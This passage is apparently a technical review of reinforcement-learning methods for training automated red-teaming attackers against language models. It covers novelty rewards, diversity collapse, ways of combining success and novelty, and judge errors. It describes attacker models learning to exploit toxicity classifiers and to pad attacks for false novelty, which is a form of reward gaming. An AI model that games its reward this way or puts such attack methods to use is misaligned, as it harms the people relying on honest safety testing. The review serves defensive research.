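Reinforcement learning can fail without any novelty reward. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on a fixed set of programming tasks, with a reward of 1 for correct code and 0 otherwise. In one run, the share of tasks it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several seeds. Lin attributes the fall to overtraining, in which the policy narrows around fragile patterns that happened to earn rewards and loses the broader skills it started with. Penalties for drifting from the original weights did not prevent it. A group-relative method gave better final results, but performance still ended about 17 points below its peak in a typical 20-step stage.

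Extra reward terms unrelated to novelty can also trigger a breakdown. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how a penalty for long answers in group-relative training can make answer length and accuracy both drop suddenly, as the model learns to avoid the penalty by giving very short answers. An entropy bonus can cause the opposite problem. When Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, entropy rose sharply and the attacker's text became incoherent.

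Learning can also stop quietly because too many groups give no signal, which *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls advantage collapse. The paper introduces a measure of how often this happens and finds that the measure predicts final performance. A tester can compute the share of groups that give no signal from rewards the program already has, but should read it alongside the success rate, because the share is high both when every attack fails and when every attack succeeds.

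Tava set three conditions for stopping a run that had broken down:

- More than 20% of attacks are invalid in three consecutive attempts at an update.
- The share of requests on which at least one of eight attacks succeeds has reached 50%, but is now at most 10% at four consecutive checkpoints.
- Six consecutive attempts at an update provide too little signal to train on.

None of the three runs met any of these conditions, and no more than 2.9% of attacks were invalid at any checkpoint after training began. So the attackers' range of attacks narrowed while training was otherwise working normally.

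### Variety in a batch and over a run

Even among successful attacks, the measured variety depends on the period measured. Suppose three attackers each write 100 batches of 16 attacks. Every attack succeeds, and any two different attacks have perpendicular embeddings. The table gives the effective number of distinct attacks, measured by the Vendi score.

| What the attacker writes | Vendi, one batch | Vendi, whole run | Mean distance, whole run |
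|---|---|---|---|
| 16 copies of one attack, with a new attack in each batch | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
| The same 16 different attacks in every batch | 16 | 16 | 0.94 |
| The same attack throughout | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a single batch, the attacker that switches looks as narrow as the one that never changes, although it has found 100 attacks. The attacker that repeats its set of 16 looks far better in any batch, but it finds nothing new after the first batch. Mean cosine distance over the whole run barely separates the attacker that switches from the one that repeats its set.

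Song and colleagues compared rewards for two kinds of variety in mathematics training. One reward favoured answers the model had rarely given earlier in training, and the other penalised answers repeated within the current batch. The history-based reward led to more solved problems and more distinct answers over all of training. The batch-based reward gave more variety at any one time. On unsolved problems, its batches of eight contained 5.4 distinct answers on average, compared with 4.9 for the history-based reward and 4.8 with no exploration reward.

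A tester who only wants a collection of attacks can measure variety over the whole run, but anyone who plans to reuse the trained attacker should check that fresh samples from the final model are also varied. In the table, the attacker that found 100 attacks during its run would generate only copies of a single attack if someone reused it.

### A diversity reward that does not move

Padmakumar and colleagues tested whether a diversity reward could restore variety lost in training. They had the untrained attacker, Qwen3-8B, write a set of reference attacks. During training, attacks that were less similar to this set on average received a higher diversity reward, which had the same weight as the reward for success.

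Because the reference set is fixed, unlike a growing archive, an attack earns the same diversity reward on its thousandth appearance as on its first. The reward pushes the attacker away from what the untrained model would write, but does not penalise repeated attacks.

Padmakumar and colleagues describe two configurations in detail, with one run for each version:

| | Diversity reward helped | Training collapsed |
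|---|---|---|
| Target and judge | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12b-it |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 3 |
| Success on goals seen in training | Slightly lower | Extremely low |
| Success on new goals | Higher | Not reported |
| Variety of successful attacks | Higher | Not reported |

In the configuration where the novelty term helped, successful attacks were more varied than even those of the untrained model. But when Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they could not find any new features. The failure is also hard to classify, because a very low success rate could mean either that the attacks were varied but did not work or that there was a complete breakdown. Padmakumar and colleagues do not report how varied or readable the failed attacks were.

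These collapses happened without a growing archive, so archive growth cannot have caused them. Too much pressure for diversity is a possible cause. According to the appendix, a successful attack earned only 0.2 in both configurations, although the main text gives 1.0 for the best version without the diversity term. At 0.2, a successful attack with an average similarity of 0.5 to the reference set would score −0.3, lower than the −0.2 for a failed attack with a similarity of 0.2. However, the configuration that improved had the same balance, so the balance cannot be the whole explanation. The two configurations also differ in target, judge and length of training, and any of these could have mattered. Padmakumar and colleagues call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that tuning the settings might fix it.

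### When a bonus prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang work out how strong an exploration bonus has to be in self-consistency training, where a model answers the same question several times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. This method does not require a known correct answer, but it reinforces whichever answer the model already gives most often, so the model tends to collapse onto one answer even if it is wrong.

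They first analyse a simplified policy that chooses among n answers to one question:

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (pᵢ − Σ pⱼ²) + c · (1/n − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and zᵢ is the score the model uses to compute it. The reward for answer i is pᵢ, the chance that another sample agrees with it, and the average reward is Σ pⱼ². The last term, with weight c, pulls all the probabilities towards 1/n.

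Suppose one answer has probability M and the others share the rest equally. The two forces balance when

c = n/(n − 1) · M · (1 − M)

Below c = 1/n, the policy collapses from all but exceptional starting points. Above c = n/(4(n − 1)), it always spreads out evenly. In between, the outcome depends on where the policy starts. For ten answers, the weight needed to restore an even spread is as follows.

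| Starting probability of the leading answer | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| Just over 10% | 0.100 |
| 20% | 0.178 |
| 30% | 0.233 |
| 40% | 0.267 |
| 50% or more | 0.278 |

With a weight of 0.2, a policy that starts at 20% returns to an even spread, while one that starts at 30% moves to 76% and stays there. Escaping a collapsed state takes up to 2.8 times the weight needed to prevent the collapse. This ratio grows with the number of answers, reaching about 25 for 100 answers.

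In group-relative training, the required weight also depends on whether the program adds the bonus before or after dividing the main reward by its standard deviation. Suppose a group of G answers has G − 1 copies of the majority answer, which earn 1 each, and one other answer, which earns 0. Hwang and Hwang give each answer a bonus of −c · log(its share of the group). The rare answer's bonus is larger by c · log(G − 1), so if the bonus is added first, the rare answer has the higher total reward when c exceeds 1/log(G − 1). If the program divides first, the gap in main reward grows from 1 to G/√(G − 1), which is 4.1 for a group of 16, and c must be larger by the same factor.

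| Weight needed | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.514 | 0.369 | 0.241 |
| Added after, to avoid collapse | 1.375 | 0.938 | 0.565 |
| Added after, to escape collapse | 1.554 | 1.526 | 1.946 |

When the program adds the bonus before the division, the weight needed to avoid collapse is also enough to escape it. When it adds the bonus after the division, escaping collapse takes a larger weight than avoiding it, and the difference increases with group size.

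Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 128 mathematics problems and groups of eight. They counted a problem as collapsed if at least 95% of the model's answers to it were the same, excluding problems that one answer had dominated from the start. In six runs without a bonus, 66–79% of problems had collapsed after 200 steps. Applying a bonus weight of 0.6 before the division reduced this to at most 2% in all six runs, but applying the same weight after the division left 62–77% collapsed in five runs. The bonus raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 56% to 71%, but lowered its success rate on a single attempt from 48% to 37%.

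These runs all began with an uncollapsed model. The evidence that escaping collapse is harder than preventing it comes from a separate test on multiple-choice questions. When the bonus was added after the division, some bonus weights kept an uncollapsed model varied but failed to free a collapsed one.

The thresholds do not apply directly to red teaming. Writing an attack more often does not raise the judge's score for it, so the reward lacks the feedback that drives collapse in self-consistency training. An attacker also chooses among far more prompts, many of which are related. The bonus counts identical answers within a group, whereas a novelty reward measures similarity to an archive.

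Suppose an attacker has settled on a trick that always works and, in a group of 16 attacks, tries something new once and fails. The 15 copies score 1 each and the new attack scores 0. To outscore the copies, the new attack needs a novelty reward that exceeds theirs by more than 1 if the program adds novelty before dividing by the group's standard deviation, or by more than 4.1 if it adds novelty afterwards. With a weight of 1, two embedding-based novelty rewards differ by at most 2, so they can't meet the second threshold. If the new attack succeeds, the judge scores all 16 attacks equally and any novelty advantage is enough. An attacker that has narrowed to one trick may therefore need a reward for novel failures to find another that works, but the same reward can lead it to varied attacks that never work.

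The advantage of acting early may carry over too, for a simpler reason. A novelty reward affects only the attacks that the attacker writes, and an attacker that has narrowed heavily rarely writes new kinds. Raising the reward's weight after variety has disappeared may therefore have little effect.

### Telling the causes apart

The best-supported explanation for narrowing is that attackers have too little incentive to try new attacks. All three of Tava's attackers narrowed without a novelty reward, and Hong and colleagues found that adding one increased variety. But these were separate experiments, and Tava's results cannot show how much of the narrowing came from retraining the target alongside the attacker.

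Too much pressure to explore can explain both attacks that vary but fail and attackers that break down. The clearest evidence comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose attacker became incoherent when they raised the weight of its entropy bonus by 50%. That bonus rewarded randomness rather than novelty, so the result gives little evidence of how much novelty reward would make an attacker break down.

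The evidence that reward drift causes collapse is weaker. Beutel and colleagues' curiosity-driven baseline was unstable and had a moving reward, but they did not compare it with a fixed one. The collapse with a fixed reference set shows that drift is not necessary for failure, though it could still make failure more likely.

A tester could separate these causes by copying an attacker partway through training and continuing in three ways: with the archive still growing, with the archive frozen, and with no novelty reward. If only the copies with a growing archive broke down, drift would be the likely cause. If the copies with a frozen archive also broke down, the novelty reward itself would be a better explanation. If copies in all three groups broke down, the cause would probably be ordinary instability of the kind Lin describes. The tester should count breakdowns rather than measure variety,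 because a frozen archive doesn't penalise repeats of attacks found after the freeze. The tester should also avoid deleting archive entries, since this can lead the attacker to return to old attacks.

Each version would need several runs. Suppose one run with a novelty reward fails and one without it succeeds. Even if the reward had no effect, a single failure would occur in the run with the reward half the time. If there are three runs of each version and only the three with the reward fail, the probability of that split by chance is 1 in 20. With five runs of each, it is 1 in 252.

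## Keeping novel attacks effective and meaningful

An attack is of little use to a tester unless it is both novel and successful, so the training program has to combine novelty and success into one objective. How it combines them determines how reward drift affects the attacker. The scores for both can also be wrong, since an attack can look new without being a new kind of attack, and a judge can mark a harmless answer as harmful.

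### Four ways to combine success and novelty

Write S for an attack's success score and B for its novelty, both between 0 and 1.

- Weighted sum: the reward is S + λB, where λ is the weight on novelty.
- Product: the reward is S × B.
- Gate: the reward is S + λB if S reaches a threshold, and S alone if it does not.
- Constraint: the attacker maximises average novelty while keeping average success at or above a set level.

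Suppose an attacker can write three attacks. X usually succeeds but is old, Y is new but usually fails, and Z is fairly new and succeeds fairly often. The table gives their rewards, with novelty weighted 2 in the sum, before and after drift halves every novelty score.

| Attack | Success | Novelty | Sum | Sum, novelty halved | Product | Product, novelty halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
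| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Under the sum, the failing attack Y scores highest at first, and Z scores highest once novelty has halved. If novelty halves again, the old attack X scores highest, with 0.95 against 0.90 for Z. The same fixed weight can therefore reward useless novelty early in training and repetition later.

The product always ranks Z first, because halving all the novelty scores halves all the products. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 also ranks Z first in both cases shown, since Y gets only 0.1 without its novelty reward. But the gate still adds the two scores for attacks that pass, so X ranks first after the second halving, as it does under the sum.

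Drift can cause a different problem when the reward is the product of success and novelty. If every novelty score falls by the same amount, the ranking of attacks can change under a product, though not under a sum. Suppose one attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.3 for novelty, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. Their products are 0.27 and 0.24, so the first ranks higher. After both lose 0.2 in novelty, the products are 0.09 and 0.16, and the second ranks higher.

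With a constraint, neither kind of drift changes the best policy. If average success must be at least 0.5, the attacker does best by writing Z 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, whether or not novelty has halved. The drawback is that the constraint applies only to the average, so a fifth of the attacks are still Y, which fails.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises both multiplying and adding each output's reward and diversity. Multiplying them can rank a much worse policy above a nearly optimal one that lacks variety. For example, an attacker that always succeeds with a novelty of 0.1 scores 0.1, while one that succeeds 30% of the time with a novelty of 0.9 scores 0.27. Adding them reduces this problem but is extremely sensitive to the scale of the two rewards.

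*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each answer's diversity score by its quality score because the two differ in scale. The diversity score is the share of other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning. On a benchmark of variety, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5.49 distinct answers after this training, compared with 2.08 after training for quality alone and 5.28 before either. Its quality scores were also higher. However, Li and colleagues also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the multiplication may not account for the whole improvement.

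*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains an attacker with a weighted sum but rescales novelty so that the lowest score in each batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This cancels any drift that multiplies every novelty score by the same factor or lowers them all by the same amount. It also gives the most novel attack in a batch the full novelty reward even if it barely differs from the others.

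They choose which version of the attacker to keep using the harmonic mean 2DT/(D + T), where D is average diversity and T is average toxicity. Like a product, it is low if either part is low. Z alone would score 0.6, while X or Y alone would score 0.18. But D and T are averaged over the whole set before they are combined, so a set with equal numbers of X and Y would score 0.5 even though neither is a good attack. In tests against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, their attacker scored 0.779 on a version of this measure, compared with 0.244 for the curiosity-driven method.

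### DiveR-CT's self-adjusting weights

DiveR-CT combines its nearest-neighbour novelty reward with constraints. Zhao and colleagues argue that a tester hardly cares whether an answer scores 0.96 or 0.83 for toxicity, and that a person might find the lower-scoring answer worse. Their attacker therefore maximises novelty, with the usual entropy bonus and drift penalty, while keeping toxicity above one threshold and gibberish below another.

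The program enforces each limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that it adjusts during training:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[ R − λ_safe · (c_safe − d_safe) − λ_gibb · (c_gibb − d_gibb) ]

Here R is the reward without the judge's score, each c is a cost, and each d is the limit on that cost's average. The safety cost is minus the probability that the answer is toxic, so a limit of −0.7 requires that probability to average at least 0.7. The gibberish cost has a limit of 0.1. The printed formula defines this cost as minus the probability of clean text, which is never positive, so the limit would have no effect. The published settings suggest that the program instead limits the average probability of unclean text to 0.1.

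After each batch, the program updates each multiplier:

λ ← min( exp(ln λ + α · λ · Ĉ), cap )

Ĉ is the batch's average cost minus the limit, and α is 0.2. Suppose the safety multiplier is 2 and the required toxicity is 0.7. If the batch's average toxicity is 0.6, Ĉ is 0.1 and the multiplier rises to about 2.08. If the average is 0.8, the multiplier falls to about 1.92. The update therefore shifts weight toward success when attacks are too weak and toward novelty when they are strong enough. The actual program also applies a small amount of momentum.

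This lets the program adjust as rewards drift. In the example with X, Y and Z, the balance point is a multiplier of 0.6, where Y and Z both earn 0.96. After novelty halves, it falls to 0.3. A designer using a fixed weight would have to predict that change before training.

Because the limit applies to the average, a more toxic answer still earns more whenever the multiplier is above zero, even though Zhao and colleagues say that they treat attacks above the threshold equally. With a multiplier of 2, an answer that scores 0.96 earns 0.26 more than one that scores 0.83. The attacker is under less pressure to maximise toxicity, but some pressure remains.

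The program also divides the combined training signal by 1 plus the two multipliers. Both multipliers start at 1, so novelty and the other unconstrained terms start with a third of the total weight. If the safety multiplier reaches its cap of 10 while the other stays at 1, the unconstrained terms' share falls to a twelfth. In one run that Zhao and colleagues plot, the safety multiplier quickly reached its cap and stayed above the chart's visible range for about the first 200 steps, so the attacker was training mainly for success during that period.

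After that, toxicity and the multiplier rose and fell in waves, with the multiplier lagging slightly. Zhao and colleagues believe that these waves help exploration. When the multiplier is low, the attacker leaves attacks that work to search for novel ones, and when the multiplier rises again, it may settle on a new topic. This is plausible, but they did not test a version with the waves damped.

### Results at matched success rates

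Diversity comparisons are fair only at similar success rates, because an attacker can gain variety by succeeding less often. Zhao and colleagues ran DiveR-CT with minimum toxicity levels of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. They then matched the curiosity-driven method to DiveR-CT's success rates by giving the judge's score a weight of 1.0, 0.4 or 0.3. The target was a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions, and an attack succeeded if the answer's toxicity score exceeded 0.5. The table gives averages over three seeds, and higher numbers mean more diversity.

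| Method | Success rate | 1 − Self-BLEU | Vendi, n-grams | Mean cosine distance | Vendi, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.004 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.559 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
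| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.964 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.767 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.969 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

DiveR-CT scores higher on every measure at all three levels. The evidence is clearest for the embedding Vendi score, where DiveR-CT scores 45–54% higher and each gap is more than twice its standard error. The gaps in mean cosine distance are too small to rule out chance.

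According to the appendix, DiveR-CT also consistently leads on other measures of variety in wording, but the appendix's own figures show exceptions. When both methods had success rates of about 69%, 67.3% of the three-word runs in the curiosity-driven attacks were distinct, compared with 64.8% for DiveR-CT.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether retraining on the attacks made the target more resistant, which is more useful evidence for a developer than a diversity score. They paired successful attacks with refusals, mixed them with twice as many ordinary instructions, and retrained the target on the mixture. Targets retrained on DiveR-CT's attacks resisted separate collections of attacks better than those retrained on attacks from the other two methods, without a general loss of ability.

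### Tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Zhao and colleagues then attacked Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models with safety training. They kept the curiosity-driven method's default success weight of 1.0 and set DiveR-CT's minimum toxicity to 0.6 so that its success rate would match that of plain reinforcement learning. The curiosity-driven attacker's success rate dropped sharply, and DiveR-CT scored higher than it on both success rate and diversity.

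The result suggests that a weight tuned for a weak target may not suit a stronger one. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the curiosity-driven method's weight in the GPT-2 experiments but not in these, so the result does not show that the method would lose after retuning.

The published examples also cast doubt on what counted as success. The classifier assigned toxicity scores of 64–83% to plain refusals from the two Llama models. DiveR-CT's successes included a mock-annoyed reply about breakfast food, which scored 63%, and the opening of a joke about French fries, which scored 94%. The program cut off the target's answers after 20 tokens, so the classifier often scored only an opening line. Some of DiveR-CT's lead may therefore come from finding more ways to trigger the classifier.

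### Paying novelty only for correct answers

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies a gate to language models that solve mathematics problems. Only correct answers earn a novelty reward, which is 1 minus the answer's similarity to its closest match among the six most recent stored correct answers to the same problem and the other correct answers in the current group. Comparing answers within the group prevents a model from filling it with copies of one new answer and collecting the full reward for each.

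Hu and colleagues add novelty after the program has subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the standard deviation:

advantage = (r − group average) / standard deviation + γ · novelty

The program sets the first part to zero if every answer in the group earns the same reward. If all the answers are correct and their novelty scores range from 0.70 to 0.74, their advantages differ by at most 0.04 when γ is 1, because the division no longer magnifies small differences in novelty. If all the answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model gets no credit for novel wrong answers.

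The order also gives novelty more weight as correct answers become more common. In a group of six with one correct answer, that answer has an advantage of about +2.24 before novelty is added, and novelty can add at most about 1. With five correct answers, each starts at only +0.45, so novelty can make up most of its total advantage.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. With ordinary group-relative training, the model solved an average of 47.1% of problems in one attempt and 66.4% in at least one of 16 attempts. With the novelty reward, the figures rose to 51.1% and 70.6%.

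In addition, when every answer in a group is wrong, the full method chooses a partial solution that the model wrote with little uncertainty and has the model continue from there. The table shows the full method's results for different novelty weights.

| Novelty weight γ | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
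| 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

Giving the novelty reward a weight of 5 did worse than using no novelty reward, even though the gate kept wrong answers from outranking correct ones. The weight therefore still needs tuning when a gate is used.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only in answers that meet a quality threshold, which varies by prompt. Answers below the threshold still receive a signal about their quality, so the model can learn to improve them. A similar approach might suit red teaming, where the same threshold may be easy to reach for one request and out of reach for another.

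### Keeping novelty at a set share of the reward

A designer can also keep the weighted sum and correct for drift by rescaling novelty. Yardımcı (2026), in *Venture*, does this for robots that learn tasks through trial and error. The novelty signal is the error of a network that tries to predict another network's output, which is larger in unfamiliar situations. The reward becomes

r + β · max(z, 0), with z = (e − a)/s

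where r is the reward for the task, e is the current error, and a and s are running estimates of its average and standard deviation. As a situation becomes familiar, its error falls and it stops earning novelty. Yardımcı sets β once, so that the average novelty earned in an attempt equals a tenth of the reward for one success.

Yardımcı tested whether the share stays near a tenth by replaying 900 recorded attempts in 205 rounds, updating the estimates in each round. The average novelty reward fell to 0.04–0.05 times the reward for a success after the first round, then settled at 0.08–0.09. When the estimates started at an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, instead of values from the first batch, the novelty reward averaged 2.3–2.9 times the reward for a success, so a robot could earn more by seeking novelty than by completing its task. Because the attempts were recorded, the test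 cannot show what happens when a robot changes its behaviour to earn more novelty reward.

Unlike ExTra, Venture rewards novelty even when an attempt fails, because the aim is to find a first success on tasks the robot cannot yet do. The first training runs showed no benefit on such tasks. On 65 tasks that the robot had not completed before training, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 attempts with the novelty reward and 5 of 1,106 without it. On ten other tasks, which Yardımcı kept out of training, the robot succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts with the reward and 66 without it, but this difference could be due to chance.

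Normalizing novelty scores with a running mean and standard deviation would keep the attacker's novelty reward from shrinking as the archive fills, but it would also hide that new attacks differ less from past ones. Suppose novelty scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so an attack that scores 0.4 has a z-score of 1. If the average later falls to 0.03 and the standard deviation to 0.01, an attack that scores 0.04 also has a z-score of 1. The attacker then earns the same reward for a difference one tenth as large, which may be only a change of wording.

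### False novelty

An attacker can easily produce text unlike anything in the archive by writing gibberish. Hong and colleagues report that their attacker easily satisfied a penalty for gibberish and that most of its attacks were not gibberish. But in examples published by Zhao and colleagues, the curiosity-driven attacker often joined several words with hyphens or ran them together. Each invented compound counts as a new word, so it lowers n-gram overlap without changing the underlying attack strategy.

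Padding has a similar effect. If an attacker adds ten new words to an old ten-word attack, only 9 of the resulting 19 two-word runs match the original. Padding can also shift the attack's embedding. If the vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), its similarity to the original falls from 1 to 0.8, although the request is the same. Beutel and colleagues use a length penalty to discourage padding. *Forty Shades of Blue* penalizes answers that are too long, in the wrong language or badly formatted, since these flaws can raise measured diversity without making an answer more useful.

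### False success

Judges also make mistakes, and all four combination rules count a false success as a real one. The clearest example is Hong and colleagues' test on Llama 2, in which a toxicity classifier flagged the answers to 196 prompts. The published examples are mostly polite corrections. The classifier gave a 99% probability of toxicity to a reply that cats cannot be friends with humans, and 51% to one that college football is not a valid sport. The target had standing instructions to explain why whenever a question made no sense, so it tended to answer muddled questions this way.

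Classifier errors alone could account for a total of 196. If the attacker wrote 40,000 attacks, as in the other instruction-following experiments, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 200 would produce about 200 false positives.

Hong and colleagues also had 16 people try to provoke the same model. They take the fact that none of these people's 100 attempts scored above 0.5 as a sign of the strength of automated red teaming. But even at the automated attacker's success rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time.

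*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a testing tool reported many successes that turned out to be mostly refusals quoting the harmful phrase. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the share of reported successes that are real:

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of attacks that truly succeed, η is the probability that the judge flags a real success, and φ is the probability that it flags a harmless answer. For simple judges that look for particular words, the paper estimates η at about 0.9 and φ at about 0.3. If half of all attacks truly succeed, 75% of reported successes are real. That figure falls to 25% if 10% of attacks succeed and to 3% if 1% succeed. False successes are therefore most common when few attacks succeed, as happens against strong targets and early in training.

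Better judges make fewer errors, but those errors can still be mostly false successes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports a manual check of two judges, using equal numbers of reported successes and failures. The judges agreed with the human reviewers in 94% and 98% of cases, and every disagreement was a false success, so about 12% and 4% of the reported successes were wrong.

A novelty reward can make false successes harder to notice. An attacker trained only for success tends to exploit the same scoring error repeatedly. In the Llama 2 examples from Zhao and colleagues, the attacker trained with plain reinforcement learning kept asking one question that the target refused to answer. A tester can spot this after reading a few attacks. A novelty reward pushes the attacker to find other scoring errors too, so the false successes can look like a wide range of weaknesses in the target.

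False entries in an archive of successes can also reduce the reward for real attacks. Suppose the judge mistakes a harmless exchange for a successful attack and it enters the archive. If the attacker then finds a real attack with a similarity of 0.95 to that entry, the single-most-similar rule gives the real attack a novelty of only 0.05. A reward that multiplies novelty by success would then be at most 0.05.

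False novelty and false success can also occur together. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) suggests that attacks containing strings of unnatural text may draw confused answers, which some judges mistake for harmful ones. Such an attack would earn both rewards, and a gate would let it through. The paper also notes that judges' error rates differ between targets, so two equally safe models can have different attack success rates.

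Judge errors can change which attack method looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) notes that standard evaluations count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its samples, so methods that produce many samples have more chances to benefit from an error. In one comparison, best-of-N, a method that tries many variants of each prompt, had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

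### Checking with a second classifier

One way to detect false successes is to rescore the attacks with a classifier not used in training. Zhao and colleagues did this for every attack generated during their GPT-2 runs. Plain reinforcement learning had a much lower success rate on the second classifier than on the training classifier, which suggests that its attacker had learned to exploit the training classifier. The drop was generally larger in runs with higher success rates. At similar success rates in training, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate than the curiosity-driven method on the second classifier.

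It is unclear which model was the second classifier, because the main text names a hate-speech model built for Danish and the appendix names an English one. If the Danish model scored these English answers, its agreement or disagreement would mean little.

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the training with Llama Guard 2, a safety model that reads the attack as well as the answer. DiveR-CT again produced more varied attacks, with an embedding Vendi score of 0.110 against 0.070 for the curiosity-driven method, and it found a new category of attacks related to cybersecurity. But in the published examples from that category, the small GPT-2 target mostly repeated the request or made up an obviously fake password, and the judge still scored the answers at 99%.

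Padmakumar and colleagues train the attacker with rubrics written by a language model. As a separate check, they test its attacks on new goals with detectors it never trained against.

A second judge helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 10% of attacks truly succeed, and each judge flags 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless answers. With one judge, 25% of reported successes are real. If both judges must flag an attack for it to count, and their errors are independent, 50% are real, but the share of real successes missed rises from 10% to 19%. If both judges wrongly flag a refusal because it contains the same rude word, the second judge does not correct the first.

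## Comparison with novelty search

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm that rewards candidate solutions only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Its reward, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, is nearly the same as DiveR-CT's. But novelty search evolves a population of candidates instead of training one policy, and it uses success only to decide when to stop.

### The algorithm

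Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced the method with robots in mazes. Each candidate is a small neural network that steers a robot. A behaviour descriptor turns what the candidate does into a vector, in this case the robot's final position. Two networks that reach the same spot by different routes therefore count as identical. The novelty of a candidate x is

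ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(b(x), b(xᵢ))

Here b is the behaviour descriptor, and the sum covers the k nearest neighbours of x in the current population and the archive together. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give a simple version in which each generation has five steps:

1. Copy members of the population with small random changes, called mutations, to produce offspring.
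2. Run the offspring and record their behaviour.
3. Compute the novelty of every parent and offspring, using the parents, the offspring and the archive as possible neighbours.
4. Add some offspring to the archive, either the most novel or a random sample.
5. Keep the most novel parents and offspring as the next population and discard the rest.

Lehman and Stanley's program, by contrast, replaces one candidate at a time. It has a population of 250 and uses k = 15. A candidate enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, which starts at 3.0. The program lowers the threshold by 5% if 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and raises it by 20% if more than four candidates enter within 2,500 evaluations. Every candidate also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

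### The maze experiment

The two mazes contain dead ends close to the goal. Lehman and Stanley compared selecting for novelty with selecting for closeness to the goal and selecting at random, in 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations each. A robot solved a maze if it finished within five units of the goal.

| Selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs, 18,274 evaluations on average | 39 of 40 runs, 35,109 evaluations on average |
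| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs, 56,334 evaluations on average | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move away from the goal before reaching it, so a reward for closeness keeps the search in dead ends. Lehman and Stanley call this deception. Novelty search escapes because robots stop earning a reward for finishing in a dead end once enough others have finished there.

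The result applies only partly to red teaming. Beutel and colleagues' plain reinforcement learning baseline nearly always succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo, so it did not get stuck by following the judge's score. Its weakness was repetition, which the maze experiment did not test because the search ended at the first solution. A target that refuses nearly everything is more like the hard maze, because the attacker may have to go through many kinds of failure before it first succeeds.

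### Part-by-part comparison

| | Novelty search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the search | A population of candidates, each with one behaviour | The weights of one policy, which can write many attacks |
| Measure of difference | Distance between behaviours | Usually distance between the embeddings of prompts |
| Role of success | Ends the search | Part of the reward, or a constraint |
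| Neighbours | Current population and archive | Usually the archive alone |
| Response to a moving reward | Rescores and reselects candidates | Adjusts its weights over many updates |

What counts as novel depends on the measure of difference. In the maze, robots are compared by their final positions, which result from their actions, so a new route to the same spot would not earn novelty. A prompt's embedding records only what the attacker wrote, so a new wording can earn novelty even when it draws the same answer from the target. Embedding the target's answers would be closer to the original method. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson) analyses how the choice of descriptor affects the search.

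Novelty search counts the current population as neighbours, which closes the loophole that lets some attackers fill a batch with copies of one new attack. If 20 offspring finish at the same new spot, each has its 15 nearest neighbours among the other 19, all at distance zero, so all 20 score zero.

### When the reward moves

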